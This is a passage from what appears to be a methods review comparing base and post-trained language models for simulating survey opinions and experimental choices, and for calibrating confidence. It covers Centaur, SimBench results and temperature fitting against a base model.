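The base models started out much closer to human opinion, but training on distributions removed most or all of their advantage. The chat model had often put a high probability on a single letter, such as A, and this training corrects that kind of error. The post-trained models must have kept much of their information about public opinion, or a small adapter could not have closed the gap so easily. The base version of Llama 2 kept a clear lead only on the GSS, which differed most from its training data.

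Only one of the seven models Cao and colleagues used was a base model, and its post-trained version did better after training. *Emulate or Estimate?* nevertheless lists them among the researchers who chose base models to avoid skewed opinions.

Training reduced the Llama 3 base model's error by 37% to 44% when only the countries were new, but by 10% to 16% when the questions were new. Suh and colleagues reduced error by 32% to 40% on new questions, probably because they trained on more than twenty times as many questions.

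Cao and colleagues also replaced the country in the prompt with a random one. After their further training, the post-trained model's error rose only from 0.067 to 0.076 with this change, compared with 0.136 before that training. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning how people in general answer rather than how countries differ. All the models' answers also varied less between countries than people's do, and the researchers caution against using any of the models to simulate surveys yet.

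Both methods treat each question separately, so they don't ensure that one simulated person's answers are consistent with each other. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) addresses this problem.

### Centaur: training on choices in psychology experiments

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict what people do in experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, covering more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants, and used the text to train an adapter for Llama 3.1 70B. They say they built on a large language model because such models have broad knowledge, and they do not present the lack of post-training as important.

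Each training text records everything one participant saw and did, choice by choice. The loss counts only the participant's choices, so the model learns to predict those and not the experimenters' instructions. Binz and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data because more passes led to overfitting.

They tested Centaur on participants it had not seen. Its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without this training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57% for the choice a person actually made. Centaur also predicted choices better than Llama in experiments that were not in its training data:

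| Experiment | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options to choose from instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Predicting a person's next choice is easier when the model can see their earlier choices. In a stricter test, Centaur played through whole experiments with its own earlier choices in place of a person's. In one task, people differ in whether they plan ahead or repeat choices that were rewarded. Centaur's runs included both strategies and mixtures of them, so it reproduced some of the variety between people and not just average behavior.

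*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions how much researchers can learn about human thinking from such results, and argues that the training data need careful examination before anyone interprets a fine-tuned model's performance. This objection matters less to researchers who only need predictions, but overlap between training and test experiments would matter to them too.

Most of SimBench's questions are unlike Centaur's training data. Hu and colleagues found that Centaur scored 8.54 on it, compared with about 1.2 for the Llama base model and 16.56 for Meta's instruction-tuned version. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people largely agree, while Centaur kept the base model's ability to predict divided answers.

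The training losses may explain this. Centaur's loss, like the pretraining loss, is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people make each choice, so training doesn't favor answers that vary less than people's. Instruction tuning does make answers less varied, but it probably also helps a model follow the question, which is useful when one answer is clearly the most popular.

The eight-point difference may exaggerate the advantage of instruction tuning, because the instruction-tuned model wrote out percentages, a method that improves post-trained models' scores.

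### Using a base model to correct a post-trained one

*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model only as a reference, so a researcher can get reliable confidence and keep the post-trained model's better answers. Like *SupportCal*, the method fits the post-trained model's temperature to the base model's probabilities without needing a set of correct answers.

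They fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same answer. An example with 100 two-option questions shows the reason. The base model is 70% confident on every question and right on 70 of them, so it is calibrated. The post-trained model is 99% confident on each. The two models agree on 80 questions and are both right on 62 of these. On the other 20, the post-trained model is right on 12 and the base model on 8. The post-trained model is therefore right on 74 questions, so its confidence should be 74%.

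If the researchers used all 100 questions, they would fit the post-trained model's confidence to the probability that the base model gives to the post-trained model's answer. That probability is 70% when the two models agree and 30% when they disagree, for an average of 62%, which would leave the post-trained model underconfident by 12 points. If they used only the 80 questions on which the two models agree, its confidence would be 70%, or 4 points too low.

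The base model's confidence applies to its own answer. When the post-trained model has learned a better answer, the base model's low probability for that answer reflects a gap in the base model's knowledge. Such questions also have a disproportionate effect on the temperature. With two options, no temperature can bring the post-trained model's probability for its own choice below 50%, so a question on which the base model gives that choice 30% always pushes the temperature higher. Luo and colleagues state a similar result for any number of options, but it is exact only for two. With four, a moderate temperature can still fit best if the base model's most likely answer is a close second for the post-trained model.

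The table gives the average ECE over the 57 subjects in MMLU.

| Post-trained model | Uncorrected | Corrected with the base model | Corrected with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

The method did about as well as one given the correct answers, partly because that other method had only a few questions per subject to learn from. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, since many MMLU subjects have only about a hundred test questions.

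The reference can be a base model other than the model's own. With Gemma 3 12B Base as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070. Two other small base models reduced it to about 0.08. A user can therefore correct a closed model's calibration without its base version, as long as the closed model's answer probabilities are accessible. However, adjusting the temperature cannot make the model's confidence better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

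Luo and colleagues also measured Llama 3.1 8B after successive stages of post-training. Its uncorrected ECE on the medical questions was 0.149 after SFT, rose further to 0.251 after preference training with DPO, and was almost unchanged at 0.252 after RLVR, which trains on checkable answers. The correction reduced all three to 0.06 or less.

### The practical costs of base models

A base model continues a document, so the researcher has to write one in which an answer comes next. Argyle and colleagues could use an unfinished sentence for votes, because few names could follow it. For other survey questions, they had to write an interview in which the interviewer listed the options and earlier replies showed the format. Even then, a base model may not give a usable answer. When asked for four words, GPT-3 sometimes produced a short essay or nothing. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, about a fifth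 of the base models' replies were unusable.

Moon and colleagues add that they had to tune temperature and other sampling settings carefully to get varied stories without contradictions. Generating thousands of long stories also takes time, although researchers can reuse them in later studies.

Base models also lack the training that teaches assistants to refuse harmful requests and avoid offensive language. This is part of their appeal for simulation, since real people hold unpleasant views and behave badly, but it makes them riskier to put in front of the public. Moon and colleagues open their paper with a warning about offensive content. Like Argyle and colleagues, they point out that accurate simulated people could help someone refine misinformation or fraud before trying it on real people.

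The most serious limit is access. Moon and colleagues note that every post-trained model began as a base model, so keeping a copy from before post-training would be enough. But only the developer can do that, and *Emulate or Estimate?* notes that developers of frontier models do not release those copies, so outside researchers must often choose between a weaker base model and a much stronger post-trained one.

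### Asking for a distribution or training on one

For estimating percentages, a strong post-trained model can make up for the lack of a base model. A 2019 Pew poll on economic inequality allows a rough comparison between asking a model for a distribution and training a model to match one. Suh and colleagues trained four small open models on old surveys. On this poll, which was not in their training data, the models had errors of 0.077 to 0.087. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Claude Opus 4.6, a far stronger model that received no such training, stated the percentages with an error of 0.089 on what appears to be the same scale. The two studies used different groups and partly different questions, so the small difference in error means little.

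Asking a model is much cheaper because it needs no survey data or training. Training makes more sense for someone who has thousands of earlier results, wants to keep the model on their own computers, or needs predictions for many groups.

Neither method produces replies in a respondent's own words. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a compromise by PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive. A language model writes a free-text opinion of a product, and a program converts it into a rating by comparing it with reference statements. Across 57 surveys about personal care products, the method ranked products by how likely people were to buy them, with about 90% of the reliability with which people's own answers repeat.

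The same paper reports a simulation of the European Social Survey in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03 when the prompt did not name the country and 0.52 when it did, with large differences between questions. It also cites a 2026 review of 25 studies that found good matches for some outcomes and distorted portrayals of groups for others. A researcher should therefore check any of these methods against real answers to similar questions from the same population before relying on it.

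### Which model for which task

| Task | Model to try first |
|---|---|
| Individual replies to read, code or interview further | A base model, with an interview transcript or life story as the prompt |
| A population's percentages, with little earlier data | A large post-trained model that states the percentages |
| Percentages for many questions, with thousands of earlier survey results | Either kind, after training on those results; a base model may be the safer start if the new survey is very different |
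| People's choices in an experiment, step by step | A model trained on individual choices, such as Centaur |
| Correct answers with reliable confidence | A post-trained model, with its temperature fitted to a base model; developers can also train with a calibration reward |
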